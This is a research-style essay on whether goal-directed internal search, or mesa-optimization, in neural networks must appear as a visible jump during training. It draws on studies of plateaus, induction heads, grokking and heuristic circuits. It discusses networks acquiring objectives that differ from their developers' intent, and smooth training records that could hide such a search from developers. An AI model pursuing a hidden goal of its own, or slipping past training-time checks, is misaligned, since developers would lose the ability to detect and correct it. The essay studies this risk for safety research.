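# Whether goal-directed internal search must form through a detectable transition during training

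## What the claim says and why it matters

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts. Some trained networks react to their input with learned rules. Others may search internally, which means they generate candidate actions or answers, predict what each would lead to, evaluate the predictions and select one. The difference matters to AI safety researchers because a network that searches can pursue an aim in situations its training never covered, and that aim may differ from the one its developers intended. One claim in this field is that such a search cannot form gradually, because its parts are useless until they work together. It would therefore have to appear abruptly, and anyone who watched the training would see it happen. If the claim is right, a training run without a visible jump has produced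 no search.

### How training works

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. They start out random, and so does the network's behaviour. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment and receives rewards. Training favours behaviour that brought more reward, and otherwise works in much the same way.

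The usual method of lowering the loss is gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out how much the loss would change if that weight moved by a tiny amount. The list of these numbers is the gradient. Then every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) is all the weights at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure is local because the gradient describes only the effects of small changes to the current weights. The update therefore leaves a weight unchanged if small changes to it don't affect the loss, however valuable that weight would become once other weights had changed. In practice, the weights also move a little at random, because each step uses a different random batch of examples.

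Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The training record consists of these checkpoints, the loss curves and the test scores. Developers can easily log loss at every step, but measurements that require looking inside the network are limited to the saved checkpoints. A transition is a change in some stated measurement that takes up a small share of training and is much faster than the change before and after it. A record is smooth if nobody saw a transition with the measurements and checkpoint spacing they used, so whether it is smooth depends on those choices as well as on the network.

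### Search and heuristics

Sokoban, a puzzle researchers often use to study planning, shows the difference between searching and reacting. The player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

A network could play by heuristics, learned rules that map a kind of situation straight to a response without comparing alternatives. For example, one rule might be to push a box onto an empty target whenever the two are in line and the way is clear. A network with enough such rules could solve many levels. In the same position, a network that searches would represent that push, predict that the box will then block the corridor a second box needs, rate the plan lower, and choose a longer route that leaves the corridor open. Such a search is goal-directed when it selects candidates by how well their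 predicted results meet a standard that the network itself represents, in this case boxes on targets.

A network that searches and one that relies on complex learned heuristics may make identical moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a Sokoban-playing network with no built-in model of the game was planning, as its play suggested. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acted. The researchers examined and altered the network's internal representations and concluded that it met all three conditions, so search can form in a network that was not designed to search.

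"Search" also has wider uses. Some researchers apply it to any general method that takes in a goal and returns a plan. They point out that people solving hard problems examine few complete candidates and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. At the other extreme, the standard elimination method solves systems of linear equations directly, without comparing candidates. The argument about sudden formation requires the narrower meaning because it depends on separate parts for proposing, predicting, evaluating and selecting, and on the connections between them.

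### Why training might produce search

The standard vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, and they call it the base optimizer. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, after a Greek word proposed as the opposite of "meta". In the terms used above, a mesa-optimizer is a network with a goal-directed internal search.

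The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not how it behaves. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but optimizes nothing; the optimizer was the person who designed it. The network's objective also need not match the one used in training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. The two objectives would lead to different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and some red furniture.

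Why would training favour search at all? One reason is variety. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. The world contains N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs costs f(x) bits of training, and the remainder spreads over the N situations. Each situation then receives

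(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, let P be 1,000 bits, and let 500 of them go to building a search that adds 10 bits in each situation. With 20 situations, heuristics alone supply 50 bits to each, and the version with search supplies only 35. With 200 situations, heuristics alone supply 5 bits and the version with search supplies 12.5. Search does better once there are more than f(x)/x situations, which is 50 here. Hubinger and colleagues say the model makes many questionable simplifications, including that building a search takes the same amount of P however varied the world is. The model suggests that more variety favors search, but it doesn't forecast what any real network will do.

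Their other main reason is compression. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a training process that favors compact solutions strongly enough might produce the general method even if it used only one maze.

Other conditions favour heuristics over search. In tic-tac-toe, simple rules are enough for perfect play, so search would add nothing. Developers have generally used far more computation to train a network than to run it once, which favours doing the work in advance and storing the results as heuristics. A penalty on running time also favours heuristics, whereas a memory that carries intermediate results from one moment to the next makes search easier to learn.

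Hubinger and colleagues also discuss what they call reachability. Gradient descent gets to a solution only along a path on which performance improves more or less all the way. Optimization algorithms are complicated, and a large portion of one may have to be in place before it improves performance. They give this as a reason training might never produce search. The claim about sudden formation is based on the same observation but concerns timing.

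### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the argument has six steps. The first four concern learning and the last two concern measurement.

1. Search needs several parts: something must propose candidates, predict their results, evaluate the predictions and select, and these must connect. (Learning)
2. Each part is useless without the others. A prediction of where a box will end up does nothing for the score if no other part evaluates it. (Learning)
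3. Gradient descent strengthens only what already helps. (Learning)
4. So the parts stay weak for a long time and then come together late and fast. (Learning)
5. So a person who watched the training would see a transition. (Measurement)
6. So a smooth training record means that no search formed. (Measurement)

Taken literally, the first three steps imply that search should never form, because gradient descent would not strengthen a part that is completely useless on its own. Step 4 requires the further assumption that weak traces of all the parts are present from the start and help each other slightly, so that their growth accelerates. Step 2 can also be disputed, because a part may be useful for something else before any search exists, in which case search could form gradually.

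Steps 1 to 4 are about the network itself and could all be true even if nobody measured it during training. Step 5 adds that the training record contains a measurement that changes when search forms, that it was taken often enough to catch the change, and that the change is larger than ordinary noise. Step 6 is the contrapositive of step 5, so it has the same weaknesses.

Even if search must form through a detectable transition, a visible jump would not by itself be a sign of search, since networks acquire other abilities abruptly too. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) cites earlier work that tied sudden drops in loss to grammar and to models' ability to pick up patterns from their input text.

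### Four meanings of "sudden"

Steps 4 and 5 don't specify what changes suddenly. It could be the loss averaged over all the data, or a tested ability, such as the share of Sokoban levels solved. It could also be an internal structure, measured for instance by how reliably an observer can read a planned push from the network's internal activity, or the weights, measured by how far they move between consecutive checkpoints. The claim can hold for one of these and fail for another, and there are cases of both.

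A sudden jump in a network's score need not reflect a sudden change in its internal structure. Small networks trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, can show an effect called grokking, in which they memorize the training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then improve on them sharply. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that such a network learns and tracked its growth. They found three continuous phases: memorization, formation of the mechanism, and removal of the memorized material. The mechanism had been gaining strength in the weights before the network suddenly improved on new examples. Modular addition is not search, and these networks were tiny, so the result leaves open how search would form.

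The overall loss can also mislead in the opposite direction. Because it is an average, many abrupt drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve. If one training example in a thousand calls for search, and the loss on those examples suddenly halves, the average falls by only about 0.05%, assuming they started out no harder than the rest. Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for such hidden changes by splitting the loss by individual example, and then splitting each example's loss by the direction in which the weights were moving. In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered the positions of the digits, but only the finer split also recovered the skill of carrying. Their formula places a breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, so a separate check is needed to determine how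 abrupt a change was.

The claim is hardest to defend if it means that the weights change suddenly. Each training step is small, so the weights hardly ever jump. A small change in the weights can still alter behaviour a great deal if the network was close to a tipping point, while a large change can leave behaviour almost the same. Kangaslahti and colleagues report sharp drops along particular directions, but these are drops in the loss attributed to movement in those directions, and they don't imply that the weights moved faster.

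If a training record looks smooth, the first question is which of these measurements was smooth. Usually it is the overall loss, which is smooth through most of training anyway. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, treats detecting transitions and studying their internal precursors as separate topics, and the grokking result shows why both are needed.

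### Why an answer is wanted

The question matters in practice when developers want a system without goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, called a Scientist AI. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. In their view, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness. Their design restricts the means to act and aims to eliminate goal-directedness. The system never trains on the effects its answers have in the world, keeps no memory between queries, and favours short theories, so a theory with a hidden agenda is penalised for its extra length. The inference machine is still a neural network, however, and they grant that agentic behaviour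 might emerge in unexpected ways and ask for more research on it.

In a later talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that agentic predictors make up such a small share of possible predictors that training is very unlikely to land on one by chance. But gradient descent does not draw networks at random, so in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) bound the risk by the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of loss before training, and the factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that both are small, but concede that neither can be computed directly in practice and name an inner optimizer in the weights as a remaining concern. Not every internal search would be dangerous here, since a predictor might search for good explanations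 without having goals for the world. Still, a developer would like evidence from the training run itself that no goal-directed search formed, and a smooth record is the easiest such evidence to get. That record is enough if all six steps hold, but if step 5 fails, the developer may be reassured by a curve that would have looked the same whether or not such a search had formed.

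## Working out whether the parts must arrive together

The case for sudden formation is strongest if each part of a search is useful only to the extent that the others work. Suppose a Sokoban-playing network proposes the right push in 10% of positions, predicts its result correctly in 10%, evaluates the prediction correctly in 10% and selects the best-rated candidate in 10%. If these successes are independent, the whole search works in one position in 10,000. Doubling the reliability of the predictions adds one more position in 10,000, so gradient descent would barely strengthen them. If the other three parts each worked 90% of the time, the same doubling would raise the search's success rate from about 7% to about 15%, a gain 729 times as large.

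Improving any one part achieves little while the parts are weak, but once they are strong, each improvement makes the others more valuable. Faint traces of every part in the random starting weights would therefore grow slowly at first and then accelerate.

### A model with multiplied parts

A small mathematical model makes this precise. Let k be the number of parts, and let u₁, u₂, …, u_k be their strengths, where 0 means absent and 1 means perfect. The loss depends only on the product of the strengths:

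L = ½(1 − u₁u₂…u_k)²

To find how fast the first part grows, work out how the loss changes when u₁ moves slightly. Gradient descent moves u₁ in the direction that lowers the loss, which in continuous time gives

du₁/dt = (1 − u₁u₂…u_k) · u₂u₃…u_k

The bracket is the remaining error. It multiplies the product of all the other parts, so a part grows slowly whenever its partners are weak. The other parts follow the same rule. If all of them start at the same strength they stay equal, and one equation describes each of them:

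du/dt = (1 − u^k) · u^(k−1)

One unit of time corresponds to 1/η training steps, where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.001, that is 1,000 steps.

If every part starts at 0.01, a single part grows at a rate of 0.99 at first and slows as the error shrinks. With three parts, each starts growing at a rate of about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. While the parts are small, the solution stays close to u = 1/(100 − t). After 50 units of time, each part has only doubled, to 0.02. After 90 units, each has reached 0.1, and ten units later the product is at about 90%.

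| Number of parts | Wait until the product reaches 10% | Rise from 10% to 90% | Rise as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 96% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 39% |
| 3 | 98 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 1.8 | 0.04% |

The rise takes about two units in every row. Extra parts lengthen the wait before it, and the rise looks sudden only because that wait is so long. With two parts, the rise still takes up more than a third of the time, so it hardly counts as a transition. With four parts, training would spend nearly all its time on the plateau, and many runs would end before the product started to rise.

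The model simplifies something that happens in actual networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, derived equations of this form for networks whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. Each layer's weights multiply the signal, so the strength of a learned association is a product of weights from every layer. During training, that strength follows an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau and then a rapid rise. A network with nonlinear units, closer to the ones developers use, behaved similarly on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues expected this to depend on the problem. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) contrasts these curves with those of shallow networks, which improve fastest at the start and then level off.

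How long the wait and the rise last also depends on how often training examples call for the ability. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) modelled each skill as two parts multiplied together. In their formulas, the wait and the rise are both inversely proportional to how often a task occurs. They compared the model with a small neural network learning five parity tasks. In each task, the network had to decide whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. After they fitted the model to the most common task alone, it predicted when the network would learn the other four.

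The same scaling applies to three parts, because a rarer task shrinks every gradient in the same proportion. If one training example in 1,000 required search, a rise that took 2,000 steps would take 2 million. The rise would still be short compared with the wait before it, but an observer looking at any 10,000 consecutive steps would see almost no change.

### When the plateau disappears

If two of the three parts stay fixed at 1 throughout training, the equation for the remaining part becomes du/dt = 1 − u, as if it were the only part. The wait falls from 98 units to 0.1, and the plateau vanishes. If only one part is fixed at 1, the other two behave as in the two-part case, with a wait of 3.5. The delay comes from having to learn the parts together, since each is easy to learn by itself.

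The model also assumes plain gradient descent, in which a tiny gradient produces a tiny step. Developers often use Adam instead, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. In an idealized, noise-free version of Adam, every part would grow at a constant speed however small its gradient. Three parts starting at 0.01 would then take slightly less time to bring the product to 10% than to bring it from 10% to 90%, so there would be no long plateau. Real gradients are noisy, and networks trained with Adam do show plateaus, but the 98 units in the table apply only to plain gradient descent.

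Multiplication doesn't guarantee a plateau, even under plain gradient descent. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) credits Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022) with observing that S-shaped loss curves often come from several interacting components. In Jermyn and Shlegeris's work, the parts are vectors (lists of numbers) instead of single strengths, and the task is to reproduce a target matrix by multiplying pairs of learned vectors. With one pair of long vectors, the random starting vectors point almost entirely in the wrong directions. The loss first falls as the wrong components shrink, then stays flat while the small correct component of each vector grows, and falls again once that component is large enough to matter.

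A matrix's rank is the number of pairs it requires. With vectors of 100 numbers, a target of rank 10 produced an even longer plateau. A target of rank 100, the highest possible, produced no plateau. The loss fell quickly and then more and more slowly, without a second drop. A hundred random vectors together cover nearly every direction, so each has a useful partner from the beginning. They also finish learning at different times, which blurs any shared transition. The result depends on the optimizer, since a plateau reappeared at full rank in informal trials with Adam.

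These experiments suggest that the number of possible combinations matters as well as the number of parts. A network with only one workable way to connect a prediction to an evaluation might train for a long time before the two match. A large network may contain many rough predictors and evaluators, and some pair may already work together a little. If so, search could begin to improve without a plateau, even though each part needs the others.

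### Clamping parts of a network during training

The model's central prediction is that the plateau should vanish if someone supplies the missing parts. Singh and colleagues tested this on induction heads, which are mechanisms in transformers, the networks behind modern language models. When the current item has occurred before, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and copies what followed it. It relies on a component in an earlier layer that attaches a record of the previous item to each item. Presumably neither the head nor this component is much use alone. Induction heads form in large language models at around the same time as a marked drop in loss, which made them an early and much-cited example of sudden learning.

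The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on short sequences. Each sequence contained images of two different handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the two characters. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could give the right label only by looking back at the earlier images and labels. Its accuracy first levelled off at 50%, while it put equal weight on the two labels in the sequence, and later jumped to 99.99%.

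To find out what caused the jump, they used a method they call clamping. From the start of training, they replaced the output of chosen parts with what a perfect version would have produced, and let the rest of the network learn as usual. They worked with a network that had a single active induction head:

- With nothing clamped, the drop in loss lasted about 200,000 iterations.
- With a perfect first layer, the drop became sharper and lasted about 75,000 iterations.
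- With everything needed to find the right label, the network had only to learn to copy that label to its output. The plateau was gone, and the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve.
- With perfect copying instead, a short plateau remained, followed by a drop of about 50,000 iterations. Finding the label therefore seemed to involve more than one part.
- With perfect copying and a perfect first layer, only the matching of images was left to learn, and the curve became much more gradual.

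Singh and colleagues inferred from this that three subcircuits interact. One records the preceding item, one matches the current image with an earlier one, and one copies the label. The experiment closely resembles fixing two of the three parts at 1. It is also stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the parts during training and saw the plateau disappear. They used Adam, so a product of parts can produce a plateau under that optimizer too. However, the networks were tiny, and one of the clamps made the task slightly easier as well as supplying the missing part. The researchers say only that the interaction "may" explain the sudden change.

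When the researchers increased the number of characters, matching became slower to learn but copying did not, and when they increased the number of labels, copying became slower but matching did not. Either change delayed the whole network's jump, so a single slow part can hold up the rest. Spare capacity shortened the delay but did not remove it. Each of the eight heads in the second layer could learn the task by itself, but a network with all eight learned it sooner.

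Some circuits form in several steps, with useful stages in between. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) gave a two-layer transformer a harder problem, in which the answer did not appear in the sequence and the network had to infer from examples which of three tasks it faced. Accuracy settled first at 30–40%, when the network ignored the examples, then at about 75%, when it used only their labels to rule out some answers, and finally at 100%, when it used the examples in full. Each step was abrupt and came with a different circuit. If search formed this way, the training record might show several modest jumps, none of which marked the arrival of the complete search process.

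### Subcircuits that compete

The product model contains only one way to lower the loss. A real network can usually lower it in several ways, and progress on one reduces the pressure to develop another. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this competition in two-layer transformers. Each network learned to predict the next symbol in sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. It could memorize the chains and recognize which one had produced a sequence, or it could form an induction head and estimate from the sequence itself which symbols tend to follow which. The second method also works for chains the network has never encountered.

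The networks memorized when the set had few chains and abruptly formed an induction head when it had many. At the boundary, about 94 chains, the researchers trained 64 networks on the same kind of data with different random seeds. Some formed the induction head early, others still had not formed it after 50,000 iterations, and few fell in between.

Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between subcircuits. The network's prediction is roughly a weighted mixture of the subcircuits' predictions. Training gives more weight to whichever subcircuit currently predicts better, and the others then receive smaller gradients. An early lead can decide the outcome, even if the losing subcircuit would eventually have done better. They tested this explanation by changing how fast each subcircuit learned. When they cut the learning rate of one part of the induction head to a tenth, the boundary rose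 to about twice as many chains. When they gave the network a label showing which chain had produced each sequence, which made memorizing faster, the boundary rose about tenfold.

The obvious alternative to search is a set of heuristics. If heuristics lower the loss early, they may remove most of the benefit of strengthening a search, which may then never form. The training record would be smooth and the model would contain no search, as the claim about sudden formation predicts. But a second run with another random seed might end differently, so one run's record is weak evidence about another.

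With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the networks first formed an induction head, then shifted gradually towards memorizing, which eventually gave a lower training loss. A mechanism that forms abruptly can therefore fade gradually, and it may be absent from the final checkpoint.

The same work helps explain how mutually dependent parts get started. In a simplified version of the network, two strengths governed the induction head: attention to the preceding symbol and matching against earlier symbols. A rough calculation suggests that only their product affects the loss, in which case nothing would push either strength away from zero. A more careful calculation shows that accidental regularities in the data also give each one a very small push of its own. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol it was on two steps earlier. When the researchers removed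 this regularity, attention to the preceding symbol grew in proportion to the square of training time, rather than to training time itself. The theory had predicted this for a part that depends on its partner. The plateau and the abrupt drop remained even with the pushes present, so a slight separate benefit for each part can start the process without making it gradual.

### From grokking to search

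None of these networks learned to search, but a forum post called *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* suggests that search could appear in the same way as grokking. Grokking, which a team at OpenAI had described in January 2022, is a long-delayed jump in performance on new examples. Hubinger and colleagues gave the name mesa-optimizers to networks with a goal-directed internal search.

The argument starts with a network that has memorized a very complex policy and receives a small reward for simplicity. A search can be much simpler than the policy it replaces, but at first it may match the memorized moves in only a few kinds of situation. Using the search in those situations still makes the network simpler if the memorized moves for them take more space than the search plus a description of where to use it. A better search matches the memorized moves in more situations and replaces more of the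 policy.

This gives a reason for training to favour a search once one exists, but it doesn't explain much about how the first one forms. The post relies on the comparison with induction heads for that. The takeover it describes is also gradual, because the search gains control of one group of situations after another. The post also repeats a speculation by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, who had analysed grokking, that ordinary smooth loss curves consist of many overlapping sudden changes. If so, a search could form suddenly and the loss might not show it.

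In the comments, a reader, LawrenceC, replied that the work on grokking does not provide a mechanism, because the setups that produce it differ materially from the training of language models. Nam and colleagues similarly note that grokking involves a gap between performance on training examples and on new ones, which cannot arise in their own model because every step uses fresh data. LawrenceC also cites experiments in which keeping the weights small enough often made networks generalize immediately on tasks that normally produce grokking. The long delay before generalization therefore depends on how the network is trained as well as on the task.

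LawrenceC still thought that grokking hints at a more fundamental point, that simple, general solutions often require many components of a network to line up. This idea underlies the product model and does not depend on memorization. After the reply, grokking no longer counts as direct evidence about language models, but whether the parts of a search really combine multiplicatively remains open.

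### The conditions the argument needs

The first requirement is that the parts multiply, so that performance stays close to zero when any one of them is missing, however good the others are. There must also be few workable ways to combine them, as the full-rank case shows. The number of parts matters as well. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) derives the conditions under which two abilities appear one after the other. Suppose one target is 10% larger than the other, and the larger must be 90% learned before the smaller is 10% learned. If each ability is a product of two weights, the paper's bounds require the product to start below about one ten-billionth of the smaller target. With three weights, the limit is between one ten-millionth and one ten-thousandth, which is far easier to meet. If a search has only two parts that depend on each other, its formation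 may therefore be hard to tell apart from everything else the network is learning.

A long wait also requires the parts to start weak. In the three-part model, raising the starting strengths from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the wait from 98 units to 8. At 0.5, the product starts above 10%, so there is no wait. Saxe and colleagues found a similar effect in deep linear networks that learned to classify handwritten digits. With ordinary random starting weights, adding layers slowed learning. When they first trained the layers to reproduce their own input, which gave the associations a strong start, extra layers no longer slowed learning. The same may apply when a developer continues training a language model with reinforcement learning. If the model can already predict the results of actions fairly well, the plateau may be short or absent in this second stage, and a record of that stage alone would leave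 out most of the parts' development.

Finally, no part may be of much benefit on its own. The tiny pushes that Gibson and colleagues found were compatible with an abrupt drop, but a large push would strengthen one part long before the others were in place. For search, this is the most doubtful condition, because a network that never compares plans might still benefit from predicting where a box will end up.

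## Checking whether search could be built up from heuristics

Besides prediction, a network can use other parts of a search without searching. If those parts are also useful alone, training could strengthen each of them separately, long before they work together.

### What each part does on its own

A language model trained on written records of Sokoban games lowers its loss by predicting where a box will end up, because the next line of the record shows the answer. A network that learns by playing isn't directly rewarded for such predictions, but it can use them to follow a rule, such as never pushing a box into a corner. The network only has to predict where one push will leave the box, and the rule keeps it from failing some levels even if it never compares that push with others.

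Many reinforcement learning methods train the network to estimate the expected future reward from its current position, and use the errors in that estimate to improve its play. Such a network has an evaluator whether or not it searches. Any network that plays also scores some moves higher than others, so it already proposes likely moves. Its output step then picks a move according to those scores, which is a simple form of selecting.

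Each of these uses differs somewhat from what a search needs. The evaluator was trained on positions that the network actually reached, but a search would use it to rate positions that the network has only predicted. The network may also represent its predictions in a form that the evaluator can't use. The connections between the parts are therefore the pieces that are least useful on their own.

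Even a small separate benefit for each part would greatly change the timing. In the product model, three parts that started at a strength of 0.01 took 98 units of time to bring their product to 10%. Suppose that each part also lowers the loss by itself, with a tenth of the weight of the joint benefit:

L = ½(1 − u₁u₂u₃)² + 0.1 · ½[(1 − u₁)² + (1 − u₂)² + (1 − u₃)²]

The wait then falls to about 3.4 units, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 1.8 units, a third of the total time instead of 2%. The figure of one tenth is invented, and the model leaves out the connections, but it shows that the plateau nearly disappears even if the parts are only modestly useful on their own.

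### Parts that formed early in an algebra task

Something similar happened in a network that learned to propose answers and rule them out. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Algebra*) trained small transformers on sequences of 200 facts such as "ab = c". The letters stood for elements of a group, a mathematical structure whose operation resembles addition on a clock. The letters' meanings changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to infer them from earlier facts in the same sequence.

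To complete "pe =", the trained network gathers the letters that have appeared in facts with p or e, since those letters belong to the same group as p and e. It then removes the ones that earlier facts exclude. If pf = a, for example, a can't also be the answer to pe, because different elements give different results when combined with p. The network doesn't predict what would follow from each candidate, so this isn't a search in the sense used here. Still, one part of the process proposes candidates and another rejects them, and neither can reliably find the answer alone.

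The proposing part formed early because it also helped the network predict facts. The second letter of a fact always comes from the same group as the first, so knowing the group's letters made the second letter easier to predict.

The network also learned a two-part mechanism for problems involving the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition. One part promotes both letters in the question as possible answers, and the other suppresses the identity. The first part formed early too, and by itself gave the network about 50% accuracy on these problems.

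The next sharp drop in loss came when the network learned to copy answers from earlier facts. Its accuracy on problems that needed rejection and on those that needed the identity element then rose together, more gradually. Todd and colleagues suggest that these two abilities build on copying and share a way of suppressing wrong answers. In the trained network, the attention head that does most of the copying also suppresses the identity element, which fits that explanation.

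However, the same network's accuracy on new questions that it couldn't answer by copying stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly. This ability therefore went through a transition even though some of the parts it depended on were rewarded early.

### Three gradual routes

Search could still form without a transition if every stage improved the network's performance. For example, look-ahead could deepen one step at a time. A network playing Sokoban might start with a rule against pushing boxes into corners, then learn to predict the position after any push and lower the push's score if that position looks bad. It would then be comparing moves by their predicted results, which is a search one step deep. Next, it could predict the result of a second push from the first predicted position, and then a third. If levels differ in how far ahead a player must look, each extra step solves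 a few more of them. A network that feeds its activity back through the same layers can reuse its predictor for every step, but a network without such a loop must learn another copy in later layers, which might add a small delay before each extra step.

Search could also take over decisions case by case. It might begin in positions where no rule applies or where two rules conflict, since comparing predicted outcomes, even poorly, can beat guessing there. As its predictions improved, it would beat the rules in more common positions, and training would give it more influence there too. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* describes a takeover like this, driven by a reward for simplicity. The first working search might still form abruptly, but it would decide too few moves to change the overall score much.

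The third route is for search to reuse parts of the heuristics. A player that relies on heuristics might keep a map of squares from which a box can never reach a target, and use it to avoid pushing boxes there. A search could use the same map to evaluate predicted positions. The network would then have to learn only the parts of search that the heuristics lacked.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of reuse in small transformers. Its task was much like the one in the clamping experiments, except that each of the 12,800 handwritten characters kept the same label throughout training. The network could copy the label from the matching image, or it could remember the character's label and find it among the two available.

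The network copied at first and later relied on memory. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted toward memory. They used almost the same second layer, and the switch came from a change in what the first layer did. Putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints changed the network's behavior little, except during the initial plateau.

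This sharing helped the network learn to copy. When the labels changed at random between sequences, so that only copying could work, a new network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly if the researchers gave it the second layer from the end of an ordinary run and kept that layer fixed. Because that layer had already been part of a copying strategy, they repeated the test with layers from a network that had only ever relied on memory. Only layers from between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into that network's training worked. Singh and colleagues think the later ones had become too specialized. In another test, networks that had fully learned to rely on memory never began to copy, even after the training data changed to allow it.

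Heuristics might therefore supply the parts of a search for only a limited time, and might later prevent the search from forming. Reuse also shortened the wait for copying, but copying still grew quickly. A search that formed this way would not follow a long plateau, but a score that measured it directly could still change quickly.

### Heuristics that never become a clean search

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post from a research training programme's winter 2022 cohort, argues that networks will mostly not use a clean search. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who has no time to work through a tree of possible moves but has instincts from years of doing so. The writers expect networks to use a similar stack of heuristics, which borrows pieces from several search procedures and skips steps where it can. In their view, the amount of searching a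 network does increases gradually, with no cut-off at which search begins.

Their main reasons come from the architecture. A clean search applies the same step repeatedly, but a transformer passes its input through a fixed series of layers, each with its own weights. To repeat a step, it needs similar machinery in several layers, which takes up space. Networks can also store many features in the same units, so the writers expect training to favour compressed rules that do several things, even if those rules miss some cases.

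According to the paper, networks that are more recurrent, meaning they send their activity back through the same weights, would need a new analysis. The Sokoban-playing network in which Bush and colleagues found planning is one of these. A language model that writes out its reasoning also reuses its weights for every word, so the argument applies best to how it produces a single word.

The post makes some testable predictions. It predicts that a network trained on small versions of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, will not rediscover the standard exact methods. It also predicts that general language models such as GPT-3 will play chess without using an internal optimizer, and that they will use different circuits for chess and Go, although the same kind of tree search could handle both.

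In the comments, one reader used the argument about space to support the opposite conclusion, saying that a layer that can hold so many things at once has room for a repeated search step, especially one that lowers the loss on many tasks. The reader also expected a network with enough layers to learn one of the standard knapsack methods. One of the writers replied that such a result would change their view quite a bit. They had already trained small networks for this kind of study but had not yet analysed them.

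The same reader cited research on 12-layer transformers that learned from examples in their input about as well as a small network does after 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Other work suggested that a transformer's estimate improves from layer to layer, which would mean it can run an iterative procedure without a loop. The writer considered this evidence inconclusive. Another reader agreed that a clean tree search was unlikely, but expected to find general problem-solving circuits that many heuristics could use.

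Part of this disagreement is about what counts as search. A stack of heuristics that never compares alternatives isn't a search as defined here, so a smooth training record would be no surprise. If the stack compares a few options crudely at first and more of them later, it is a search, but one that emerged at no clear point in training. The post gives reasons to expect both kinds but no measurements of how common either is.

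Language models can solve many arithmetic problems with heuristics alone. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models solve problems such as 226 − 68. They swapped internal activity between problems to find which components affected the answer. In each of the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough for the model to get most answers right. They classified 91% of these neurons as simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Each rule adds a little to the correct answer's score, and together they usually make it the highest. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

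To see how the rules developed, Nikankin and colleagues examined one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The share of the final rules present in the model grew gradually. At every checkpoint, accuracy fell almost to zero when they switched off 25 neurons per layer that implemented rules relevant to the problem. This suggests that the model didn't rely on another mechanism earlier in that period. They conclude that the heuristics emerged steadily rather than abruptly.

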